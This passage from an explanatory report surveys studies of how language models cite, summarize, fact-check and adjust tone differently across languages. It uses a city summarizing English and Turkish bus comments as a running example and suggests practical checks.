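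This means two people in the city could get different facts from the same comments. An official who asks in English might read that the last bus leaves at eleven, while a resident who asks in Turkish reads that it leaves at nine, and neither would know that the comments disagree.

### Which source a model cites

A summary with citations lets staff check each point against the comments, provided that the citations are right. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested whether they are less likely to be right when the source isn't in English. (Dayeon Ki led both this study and the Wikipedia test.)

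The researchers looked at the probabilities inside the model instead of counting the citations in finished reports, because citation counts could reflect differences in how relevant the documents in each language were. They started with 270 English questions and English web documents that helped to answer them. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question, with numbered sources. After automatic checks, 792 sentences remained, each with one verified source.

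A test model then received the question, the documents and one of these sentences, followed by the opening bracket of a citation, so the correct next token was the number of the source document. The researchers recorded whether the model ranked that number as the most probable next token. They then translated the source document and repeated the test, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the documents.

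The researchers tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 in English and eight other languages. The table shows how often four of the models chose the right source.

| Language of the source | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya 23 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.4% | 60.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Spanish | 62.1% | 49.1% | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| Chinese | 59.9% | 46.3% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
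| Arabic | 59.5% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 67.3% |
| Bengali | 56.6% | 27.2% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 53.0% | 22.4% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

Every model did best with English sources. The researchers call this a preference, but the table alone doesn't establish one. The model has to match a sentence that o3 wrote in English from the English documents, so the sentence probably shares some of their wording. A model that is worse at connecting an English sentence with a Swahili document would show the same drop even if it didn't favor English sources.

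Another experiment comes closer to measuring preference. For 231 other questions, the researchers supplied one relevant document and one irrelevant document, usually on a similar topic. When they translated only the relevant document from English into another language, the models cited it less often than when both were in English. When they translated only the irrelevant document, the models cited the relevant one more often. The models therefore sometimes cited an English document that didn't support the sentence instead of a document in another language that did.

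The researchers also ran the main test with questions and sentences in the other eight languages. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the source was in the language of the question and every other document was in English. This arrangement generally worked better than having all the documents in the language of the question. The contrast may have helped the models pick out the right document. If so, a model asked a question in Turkish might cite a Turkish comment more reliably when the other comments are in English than when many of them are also in Turkish.

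The source's position in the context also mattered. For every model, the average gap between English and the other languages was widest when the source was in the middle, where models generally use information less reliably. If the city pastes all 1,000 comments into one prompt in random order, most of the Turkish ones will be in the middle.

The researchers could also see roughly when Llama 3.1 8B chose which source to cite. The model processes text in 32 steps, called layers, and citation numbers began to appear around layers 18 to 20. If a wrong number was the leading candidate by layer 23, it usually remained so, so there was little sign that the model first favored an English source and then switched to the correct one.

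### Whether resource level explains the pattern

The citation results partly support the explanation that models favor the languages most common in their training data. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 23.9 percentage points for Swahili and 18.0 for Bengali, but by only 8.1 for Spanish. The pattern is weaker in the larger models. Gemma 3 27B lost less accuracy in Bengali than in Chinese or Russian, and Llama 3.3 70B lost as much in Arabic as in Swahili.

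The Wikipedia test also gives mixed results. Ki and colleagues measured the probability three small models assigned to the non-English article's answer when the articles contradicted each other. Changing the language of the question shifted this probability by 28.0 percentage points for Bengali and 12.6 for French, which fits the explanation. But they found no clear relationship between resource level and the answers the models actually gave.

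The results from the planted contradictions don't fit well with the idea that models favor sources in languages with more training text. Eight of 12 models favored Turkish over English, although English has far more training text. Models also favored Turkish over Russian by a wide margin, even though Russian is a high-resource language.

Zhao and colleagues argue that resource level determines which passage a model follows when a question requires reasoning, while a shared alphabet matters more for names and simple facts. But they describe Bengali as high-resource in one place and lower-resource in another, and some of their figures on reasoning questions don't follow resource level. When a passage in the same language contradicted a correct answer from memory, the models kept that answer 30.7% of the time in English, 30.5% in Icelandic and 26.0% in Japanese.

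A language's resource level probably matters most when a model has trouble interpreting a document or matching it with a sentence in another language. It seems less useful for predicting which of two documents a model will follow once it has interpreted both correctly. The city therefore can't tell from Turkish's resource level whether its model will give Turkish comments too much or too little weight. It can find out with a swap test, by planting pairs of contradictory comments, swapping their languages and counting how often the model follows the comment in each language.

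### Getting disagreements into the summary

The most direct step is for the city's prompt to ask for disagreements, for example: "If comments disagree about a fact, list each version with the numbers of the comments that support it." Östling and Kurfalı cite a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions. When the models looked for contradictions that occurred naturally in documents, only about half of those they flagged were real. Staff would have to check a fair number of false alarms, and the model would still miss some disagreements. Östling and Kurfalı did not test such an instruction on their own mixed-language collections.

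A second option is to ask the same question in each language and compare the answers. Nobody in these studies tested this as a way of finding disagreements, but the Wikipedia test results suggest it could work. GPT-5.5's two rates for the original fact in the swapped articles were 76.5% and 20.4%, so its answer must have changed on at least 56% of the questions. Each change would have alerted a reader to the conflict. But the method only works for specific questions, so someone has to know what to ask.

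Some evidence supports changing the order of the documents. Wu and colleagues varied the English document's position among the eight and asked questions in English. Both Qwen2 7B and GPT-3.5 gave the English answer most often when that document came first, and the researchers advise putting English documents later. For the city, shuffling the comments and running the prompt several times is probably better, because it doesn't put either language at a fixed disadvantage. But shuffling won't remove the preference for the language of the question. Ki and colleagues randomized the order of their articles and still found the large gap described earlier.

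Wu and colleagues also tested whether repetition could outweigh the preference for English. With Qwen2 7B, three non-English documents giving the same answer were enough to match one English document, and it took four with GPT-3.5. They recommend adding more non-English documents, which makes sense for a search system that can fetch them but doesn't help the city, which has nine English comments for every Turkish one and can't create more Turkish ones. If repetition has that much effect, a wrong time in several English comments could easily outweigh a correct one in Turkish.

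Another approach is to summarize each language separately and then merge the summaries. None of these studies tested it. In the first step, the Turkish comments would not compete with the English ones. If the model writes both summaries in English, the merging step also involves only one language, although any mistakes in understanding the Turkish will carry over.

The list for each language needs to be longer than the final one. In the earlier example, 30 English and 30 Turkish comments complained about the cancelled evening route. Thirty complaints might not reach the top ten among 900 English comments, so merging two top-ten lists could miss half of the complaints. Lists of 30 or 40 topics, with a comment count for each, would avoid this. The counts also keep a concern raised by five Turkish commenters from getting the same weight as one raised by 200 English commenters.

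Separate summaries can hide contradictions, because each may omit the detail the comments disagree on. For facts that matter, the city could have the model extract every claim about a bus time into a table with the route, stop, time and comment number. Ordinary code can then list the routes with more than one time for the same stop. This method is also untested, but the model never has to choose between two comments, so a preference for one language is less likely to affect the result.

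Once staff know about a disagreement, they can often settle it by checking the timetable. If they can't, the summary should give both versions, such as "Twelve comments put the last bus at eleven and three put it at nine." The larger number is not proof, since all twelve may be repeating an old timetable. Noting when each group wrote and which stop they use also helps, because both times may be correct for different stops.

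## Writing the summary: coverage, accuracy and tone

A model can have a comment in its context window and still leave it out of the ten points, misreport it or soften it.

### Which languages reach the summary

News is a good test of coverage because outlets in many countries report the same event. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *GLOBESUMM*, collected 4,687 articles in 26 languages about 370 events from 2023, with at least ten articles in different languages for each event. The task is to write one summary of all the articles on an event, dropping repetition, keeping details that only one article reports, and resolving contradictions. For example, one article put the death toll from floods in Rwanda at 109 and a later one at 129, so the summary should give the later figure.

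The researchers checked each sentence of a summary against each source article with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. If six of ten sentences followed from the Greek article, Greek scored 0.6 for that summary. They averaged each language's scores over all summaries that involved it, then converted the averages into shares. Summaries by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 7B drew mostly on articles in high-resource languages such as English and Spanish, and very little on those in Hindi, Greek and Hebrew. The researchers left GPT-4 out of this test because of the cost.

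The measurement may exaggerate the gap. The entailment model couldn't handle long texts in many languages, so a language model first condensed and translated each article. If that step lost more of a Hebrew article than of a Spanish one, summary sentences that came from the Hebrew article would fail the check. The dataset also has only nine Hebrew articles, compared with 307 in Spanish. And a short Hindi report on a faraway election will support fewer summary sentences than a long Spanish one, even if the summarizing model has no preference for either language.

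The mixed-language news dataset from Gao and colleagues would allow a cleaner test. They started with clusters of English articles and machine-translated many of them into German, French or Spanish, keeping only translations that preserved most of the original wording when translated back. Since every cluster also exists entirely in English, a researcher could summarize both versions and see which points are missing from the summary when an article is in German.

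Gao and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. On single words, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 40.8, Claude 2.1 scored 40.5 and GPT-4 scored 39.0. These scores don't measure coverage by language. A summary that left out the only German article in a cluster could still score well if an English article contained the same news.

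A newer test, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), uses 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006, when the Parliament still published official translations. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B summarized each debate in English, once from the multilingual transcript and once from the English translation. Another model, Qwen3, then extracted each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared it with the original speech. Three people checked a sample of these extracts and found 96% of them accurate.

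The summaries represented speakers of lower-resource languages less well. The two Claude models clearly represented speeches in other languages worse than speeches in English. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 showed no detectable language penalty for speeches in the middle of a debate, but only because they represented nearly all of those speeches badly. The order of the speeches affected how well they were represented more than their language did.

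The researchers expected the language penalty to disappear when the models read the English translations, but it didn't. They suggest that the official translations had already lost content, partly because the Parliament often translated through a third language. The similarity measure could also be responsible, because it compared each English extract with the speech in its original language, so only English speeches were compared with text in the same language. The researchers acknowledge that such measures work less well in low-resource languages. Comparing the extracts with the official translations as well would help separate these explanations.

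Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order, and it made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall. Summarizing each speech separately and then combining the results worked better, but it barely helped speakers of other languages. Summarizing the city's comments one by one should therefore help those in the middle of a long prompt, but it may not close a gap between Turkish and English.

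The newest model in these coverage tests is Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, so the tests don't show how evenly the models of late 2026 cover different languages.

### Unsupported and altered statements

A summary can cover the Turkish comments and still misreport them. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on documents in English, Czech, German, French, Chinese and Ukrainian, with summaries in the same six languages. People then checked summaries of 100 documents by GPT-4 and two open models for factual errors. The open models were checked both before and after fine-tuning on summaries. The table gives the percentage of summaries with each kind of error.

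| Model | Unsupported event | Wrong detail | Contradicted action | Wrong person or thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 23 | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Vicuna 13B, fine-tuned | 17 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Fine-tuning raised Llama 2's ROUGE score for single words from 21.5 to 37.7, far above GPT-4's 25.7, even though unsupported events in its summaries rose from 17 to 23. That increase could be chance, but Vicuna's errors rose in the same way. The researchers suspect that the human-written summaries used for training included background facts missing from the documents, and that this taught the models to add unsupported details.

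The researchers didn't report errors by source language, so their results don't show whether the models misreport Ukrainian documents more often than English ones. They cut long documents to 3,600 tokens. If Ukrainian needs more tokens per word, the models received less of a long Ukrainian document than of an equally long English one, and any comparison of errors between the two languages would have to account for that.

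*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) reports quality scores for summaries written in different languages by Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model. When the model wrote directly in the target language, its average score was 4.40 in Chinese, 4.01 in German and 3.41 in Japanese, compared with 4.52 in English. Two methods that handled translation as a separate step scored higher in Japanese, at 3.70 and 3.83, but the choice of method made much less difference in the other languages.

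Repeating such a test in a low-resource language would require human readers. In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) found that LLM judges may be less reliable in these languages, so a low score could result from a judging error rather than a poor summary.

### Text that switches language

*CS-Sum* (Suresh, Surana and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates by language for conversations that mix two languages. Native speakers rewrote English conversations as mixtures of English with Mandarin, Tamil or Malay, producing about 900 to 1,300 for each language pair. Ten models summarized them in English. The researchers scored the summaries with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the words in a summary with those in a reference and gives a perfect match a score of 1.

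GPT-4o then checked the nine open models' summaries for three kinds of error: ignoring important non-English content, misunderstanding it, and attributing a statement to the wrong speaker. Here are the results for two of the models.

| Model | Mixed with English | BERTScore | Ignored content | Changed meaning | Wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mandarin | 0.81 | 72% | 33% | 10% |
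| Qwen2.5 7B | Tamil | 0.89 | 92% | 76% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Malay | 0.90 | 79% | 36% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mandarin | 0.90 | 60% | 19% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tamil | 0.89 | 71% | 35% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Malay | 0.90 | 60% | 18% | 9% |

Qwen's BERTScore was higher for Tamil than for Mandarin, although its Tamil summaries had far more errors. Some models wrote partly or entirely in Chinese when summarizing the Mandarin conversations, which lowers the automatic score even when the content is right.

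In one of the Tamil conversations, a job interviewer asks *Enga company pathi enna therium ungaluku?* ("What do you know about our company?"). The applicant replies that it makes children's toys and has a branch in Shanghai, and later asks for a job in sales. One model's summary swaps their roles, so that the applicant describes "their current company" and the interviewer shows interest in a sales position.

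The English words in the conversation, such as "company", "sales department" and "salary", show the topic but not who is applying to whom. That is clear from the Tamil word *enga*, which means "our" but excludes the listener, so the company can't be the applicant's. A reader who saw only the summary would have no reason to doubt it, because it is fluent and gets most of the figures right.

Automatic scores are poor at catching such reversals because the summary still contains nearly all the right words. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary debate about office spending, in which John supports buying doughnuts and Paul opposes it. A summary that swapped their opinions had a BERTScore of 0.72, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.62.

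A model could misread a bus comment in the same way. Suppose a resident writes *Arkadaşım "the driver was rude" dedi, bence değildi* ("My friend said 'the driver was rude', but I don't think so"). A model that relied on the English words would count this as a complaint about the driver.

The error rates in the table are less certain than they look. GPT-4o assigned the labels and may itself have trouble with Tamil. It was told to count any summary that left out important non-English content as an error, and short summaries always leave something out. Suresh and colleagues had the English originals but didn't report error rates for summaries of those, so we can't tell how many omissions are due to mixing languages. They also write that more than half of every model's summaries ignored non-English content, but SEA-LION did so in only 48% of its Malay summaries.

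The nine models with reported error rates are all small, with at most 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o had the best automatic scores overall, but no error rates are reported for it because it served only as the judge. Newer and larger models may do much better.

Having a model translate the conversation into English first seldom improved its scores. The main exceptions were Qwen2.5 7B and SeaLLM 7B, whose ROUGE scores on the Mandarin conversations rose by 27% and 19%. These two models had the lowest BERTScores on Mandarin, so translation may have helped mainly by keeping their summaries in English.

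### How a summary frames a case

A summary can be accurate and still influence a decision by giving more space to one side's arguments. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for this. They used 70 short texts, in English and in a checked Dutch translation, about requests such as a loan, a visa or parole. Each text included arguments for and against the request. By varying the person's age, gender and background, along with the instructions, they produced 176,400 summarization prompts.

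After the models summarized the texts, a script masked every word that revealed who the person was. A model then read the masked summary and decided whether to grant the request. Any remaining difference between groups would have to come from how the summary presented the arguments. The researchers found almost no difference. The one significant result, for 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries, could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. But when the models made decisions from the full texts, they favored women, younger people and people described as African American.

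The difference between the languages was much larger. The paper compares demographic gaps across languages, but its regression results can also be used to calculate the probability of a "yes" in each language. The table shows this probability for a typical request from a 65-year-old European-American man, the study's reference group, in the prompts that stated his background and gender.

| Model | Text it judged | English | Dutch |
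|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Full request | 52% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 46% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Full request | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | Summary | 49% | 80% |

GPT-4o treated the full requests alike in both languages, but when it worked from summaries, the gap between languages was 31 percentage points. Testing only its decisions on the full requests would have suggested that language made no difference. GPT-3.5 had a large gap on the full requests and almost none on the summaries.

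GPT-4o's Dutch summaries may have kept more of the arguments in favor, or the model may be more likely to answer yes when given a short Dutch text. The masking script may also have affected the two languages differently. Translating the Dutch summaries into English and asking again would help show which explanation is right. A city council could reach different decisions about the evening route depending on whether it works from an English or a Turkish summary.

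### Tone

Tone can also vary with the language a model writes in. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in which people asked Claude to do a subjective task, such as giving feedback or advice. The sample drew equally on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and on 20 languages.

Claude labeled each conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together and arranged them along four axes:

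- deference or caution
- warmth or rigor
- depth or brevity
- candor or execution, meaning openness about uncertainty or a polished, confident answer

Together, the four axes captured 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so most of the variation lies outside them.

The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and more often affirmed people's ideas. It emphasized rigor most in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

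The study examined chat replies rather than summaries. A chatbot has a reason to encourage someone who asks about their own plan, but little reason to be encouraging when it summarizes what 1,000 strangers think of a bus service. The prompt and reply in a chat are also usually in the same language, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reply's. It gives no reason to expect an English summary to treat Turkish comments more gently than English ones.

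It does suggest that an English report and a Turkish report on the same comments could differ in tone. One might call the service "unreliable" while the other says "some residents see room for improvement", even though both use the same counts. A difference in candor could matter too. Claude leaned most towards candor in Dutch and most towards execution in Indonesian, and a more confident summary might not mention that the comments about the last bus conflict.

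The effect on any one report may be small. The three models' averages differed from the overall average by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation on any axis. If the differences between languages are about as small, chance will often matter more than language in a single pair of reports. The city can avoid the problem by having the model write the verdict once, with the counts in the sentence, and having a professional translate it. A sentence with counts, such as "Sixty of 1,000 comments complain about the cancelled evening route", leaves little room for the tone to change.

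### Tracing each point to its comments

To see whose comments a summary rests on, the city has to link each point to individual comments. It could ask the model to cite comment numbers as it writes, but the citation tests described earlier found that models identify non-English sources less reliably. A separate check is safer:

1. Give every comment a number, and store its language in a separate table.
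2. For each point and each comment, ask an LLM judge, "Does this comment support this point?"
3. Have ordinary code count the supporting comments in each language.
4. For each comment, ask the judge, "Would someone who read only the summary know about this comment's main concern?" Count the answers by language too.

The second step adapts Ye and colleagues' method for news, and the fourth resembles how Cunningham and colleagues looked for each speaker in a summary. With ten points and 1,000 comments, the second step requires 10,000 questions. That would cost about $8 at the rate for GPT-6.1 in the exam test described earlier, which was $0.82 per 1,000 verdicts.

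For three of the points, the counts might look like this:

| Point | English comments | Turkish comments | Share of English | Share of Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses often run late | 180 | 12 | 20% | 12% |
| The evening route should return | 30 | 30 | 3% | 30% |
| Seats are dirty | 55 | 0 | 6% | 0% |

The last two columns matter because English comments will outnumber Turkish ones on most points. The summary might well mention how much the two groups differ on the evening route.

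The question in step 2 will catch a complaint the model invented, because no comment will support it. It won't catch the model merging the evening route into a vague point about "service levels", because many comments in both languages will support that point. Only the question in step 4 will reveal that problem.

Suppose step 4 shows that the summary misses the main concern of 270 of the 900 English comments (30%) and 52 of the 100 Turkish ones (52%). The summary could be covering the Turkish comments less well, or the judge could be less accurate in Turkish. Someone who reads Turkish should check the 52 and a sample of those the judge counted as covered. If the summary includes the concerns in 20 of the 52 and the judge was right about the other Turkish comments, the Turkish figure falls to 32%, and the judge's errors caused most of the gap.

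## Checking claims when the model's knowledge varies by language

Suppose a resident writes that people over 65 travel free under national law. If the model's knowledge includes this law, it can report the claim as a fact. Otherwise, it might write "one resident claims", or drop the comment because it looks unreliable. If that knowledge is available in English but not in Turkish, the model could treat the same comment differently depending on which language it is written in.

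This is an inference, because the available studies test knowledge and summarizing separately. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a model draws on its own knowledge even when it assesses text from a search. The earlier tests by Zhao and colleagues offer some support, since the models sometimes kept an answer from memory when a passage contradicted it.

The risk is small for a comment about a late bus, since the model has no information about that bus. It is greater for news, where many claims concern people, places and laws that appear in the training data.

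### The same claims in eight languages

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether eight open models could tell true claims from false ones in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. It used 1,500 claims, half of them true, such as that Colorado borders Wyoming, and half false, such as that Croatia borders Bulgaria. Every claim comes from one of 18 sentence templates, and almost three quarters are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages, although the paper describes the set as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models check rumors or breaking news.

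The instruction was in the language of the claim, but the model had to answer TRUE or FALSE in English. The researchers scored each claim by how much more strongly the model leaned towards TRUE than FALSE. They calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that answers TRUE to everything can still have a high AUROC.

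The average was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of 0.046 when calculated from the unrounded averages. Given 100 pairs of one true and one false claim, the models would put about five more pairs in the wrong order in the other languages than in English.

| Model | English | Turkish | Arabic | Average of the seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.669 | 0.523 | 0.740 |
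| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.639 | 0.585 | 0.704 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.820 | 0.844 | 0.838 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.859 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.833 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.877 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.820 | 0.642 | 0.830 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.865 |

The paper gives DeepSeek's average as 0.861, which appears to leave out Arabic. Including Arabic raises the average gap across the eight models from 0.046 to 0.050.

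Most of the gap comes from the two smallest models. Llama-3B was close to guessing in Arabic, while Qwen-32B was almost as good in the other languages as in English. All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller still in the strongest models of late 2026.

Some low scores may come from the wording of the claims. The templates insert names without changing their endings, which produces ungrammatical Polish, and the researchers did not review the translations themselves.

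A software fault can also look like a gap in a model's knowledge. DeepSeek-67B first scored 0.501 in Chinese because its tokenizer was deleting all non-Latin text, so the model received the same empty prompt every time. With a working tokenizer, it scored 0.855. The researchers then converted every prompt into tokens and back for all eight models to check that no text was lost. A city that runs its own model can run the same check on a few comments in each language.

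### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model may get a claim wrong because it lacks the fact, or because it has the fact in some internal form that doesn't affect its answer. To distinguish these cases, Ahmad and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model to tell true claims from false ones. They trained it on half of the claims and tested it on the other half.

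For Llama-3B in Arabic, the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.523 and the probe reached 0.871, so the model contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

Across all eight models, the probes averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. This difference, 0.026 before rounding, is the part of the gap that comes from what the models fail to encode. The models' answers then fell short of the probes by 0.066 in English and 0.086 elsewhere. The extra loss outside English, 0.021 before rounding, is what they encode but fail to express. (Including DeepSeek's Arabic answers would raise that second part to about 0.024.)

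The split between failures to express knowledge and failures to encode it varies between models. Llama-3B's gap was mostly a failure to express (0.087, against 0.030 for encoding), while Mistral-7B's was more even (0.060 for expression and 0.070 for encoding).

A probe can overstate a model's knowledge. It learns from labeled examples built on the same templates as the test claims, so it may pick up patterns that the model never uses. The split shows that useful information is present, but not that the model "believes" the right answer.

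### Repairing the answer with a shift and a rotation

The paper proposes a repair called RoSh and explains it with a toy model whose internal state is three numbers. Only the first number determines the model's judgment of a claim, and a higher value means "true". The example below shows the two steps of the repair on four claims in English and Arabic.

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic after the shift | Arabic after the rotation |
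|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In English, the true claims score 2 and the false ones −2. In Arabic, the true and false claims both score 4 and 6, so the model does no better than chance. But the second number is still 7 for the true claims and 3 for the false ones, so a probe would separate them perfectly, although the model doesn't use that number.

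The shift subtracts the Arabic average, (5, 5, 0), and adds the English average, (0, 0, 0). The scores are now −1 and 1 for both the true and the false claims, so they still don't separate true claims from false ones. A 90-degree rotation then turns each (*x*, *y*, 0) into (*y*, −*x*, 0). This moves the useful number into the first position, and every Arabic claim now exactly matches its English counterpart.

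A real model's state has thousands of numbers, but the calculation has the same form:

corrected state = (state − average for the language) × *R* + English average

*R* is the rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that brings the model's states for 750 claims in the other language as close as possible to its states for the same claims in English. If the rows of *A* are the other language's states and the rows of *B* are the English states, each with its language's average subtracted, *R* minimizes the total squared difference between *AR* and *B*. The researchers applied the correction at three layers for each language. They used true-or-false labels to choose the layers but didn't need them to calculate *R*.

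Because *R* preserves all distances, the correction is reversible and can't add or remove information. Any improvement must come from making existing information easier for the rest of the model to use.

The repair closed an average of 75% of the gap on the 750 claims the researchers had set aside. Llama-3B rose from 0.523 to 0.841 in Arabic and from 0.669 to 0.798 in Turkish, though Mistral-7B reached only 0.674 in Arabic. Among claims the models got right in English, the share they got wrong in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%.

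The 75% figure is probably somewhat too high. It falls to about 68% when DeepSeek's Arabic scores are included. The researchers also tuned the choice of layers for every language except English, which they left unchanged. After the repair, Mistral-7B scored 0.896 in Portuguese, compared with 0.834 in English, so the procedure can raise a language's score above the English level.

The paper reports eleven controls, each changing one part of the procedure. The table shows results for six of these controls, the full repair, and the unrepaired models, averaged over the models and the seven other languages.

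| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full repair | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| No repair | 0.820 |
| Random shift | 0.819 |
| Right rotation at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Any linear map, not just a rotation | 0.786 |
| Each claim matched with the wrong English claim | 0.621 |

The last row uses the same states and averages as the full repair but pairs the states incorrectly, so the gain depends on matching the same content across languages. 750 examples are too few to fit a map with thousands of dimensions, so the unrestricted map distorted new claims and did worse than no repair.

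The repair requires access to the model's internal states, so the city could use it with an open model but not with GPT or Claude through their usual interfaces. The researchers tested the repair only on one-word verdicts, so its effect on a written summary is unknown.

### Rejecting false statements

AUROC doesn't show whether a model answers "true" or "false" too often, which matters when the model decides which claims to report. In SWORD, also from September 2026, Park and colleagues measured this tendency by scoring true and false statements separately. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by replacing one of the two things the fact connects, twice at random and twice with a more plausible substitute. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote all the statements in eight languages, and five models judged them using an English instruction.

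Llama 3.1 8B rejected 56–58% of the plausible false statements in German but 29–30% in Korean. It accepted slightly more of the true statements in Korean (88%) than in German (85%). The same model's German and Korean scores on a standard multilingual exam differ by only five points.

The table compares English and Korean for all five models, using the plausible false statements. The last two columns give balanced accuracy.

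| Model | True: English | True: Korean | False: English | False: Korean | Balanced: English | Balanced: Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 88% | 76% | 30% | 78% | 59% |
| Mistral Nemo | 79% | 76% | 77% | 54% | 78% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 67% | 87% | 87% | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% | 40% | 86% | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 22% | 70% | 77% | 64% | 49% |

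The two Qwen models seem to lean towards answering "false" in Korean. They did better on false statements in Korean than in English, but they also rejected most of the true ones. All five models had lower balanced accuracy in Korean, though the difference was small for Gemini.

If these tendencies carried over to summaries, Llama would repeat more false claims from Korean comments, and Qwen would cast doubt on more true ones. An official might conclude that Korean speakers were well informed or badly misinformed, depending on which model wrote the summary.

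In 59 of 80 comparisons, the models were also no better at rejecting random false statements than plausible ones. Park and colleagues suggest that models rely on how familiar a combination of names is, and that very odd combinations make their answers unstable.

Some of the "false" statements may be true, because the researchers checked only that Wikidata didn't contain them, and Wikidata is incomplete. They also couldn't check the quality of the German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese sentences. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, which may explain part of its result. A team choosing a small model should first check its list of supported languages.

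### Connecting names across languages

A model may recall a fact in only one language because it hasn't connected the names that different languages use for the same thing. For example, it may have learned facts about "France" from English text without fully linking them to フランス, the Japanese name. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in October 2025 with 12 models of up to 13 billion parameters, 17 languages including Turkish, and 2,619 facts. For each fact, such as the capital of France, they asked each model for the answer in every language. They also asked it to translate the names in the fact, in this case "France" and "Paris".

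Models answered correctly in both languages more often when they translated names well between the two. Across the 136 language pairs, the correlation was above 0.7 for translating the subject of the fact (such as France) and above 0.5 for translating the answer (such as Paris). When a model couldn't translate either name in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time.

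That makes the link between names nearly a requirement, but it explains little of the inconsistency in the better models. Gemma 12B translated at least one name correctly for over 99% of the facts, yet it answered only 64% correctly in both languages. Most of its failures must have other causes, which could include not knowing the fact in any language.

The researchers also tried adding the English name to the question, as in フランス (France). This raised the consistency score of Llama 8B from 0.74 to 0.82, and that of OLMo 13B, a model trained mainly on English, from 0.39 to 0.55. Replacing the original name with the English one helped less. The city could do the same when it asks a model to check a claim, for example by writing *Sayıştay* (Court of Accounts). Adding the name takes little effort, though the researchers tested it on recalling facts rather than on judging claims.

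### Answers about governments

If a model's answers about borders or capitals differ between languages, at least one answer is wrong. Political questions often have no agreed answer, and text in different languages may lean toward different answers.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then compared each pair of answers without knowing which was which, and chose the one more favorable to China. On average, 75.3% chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

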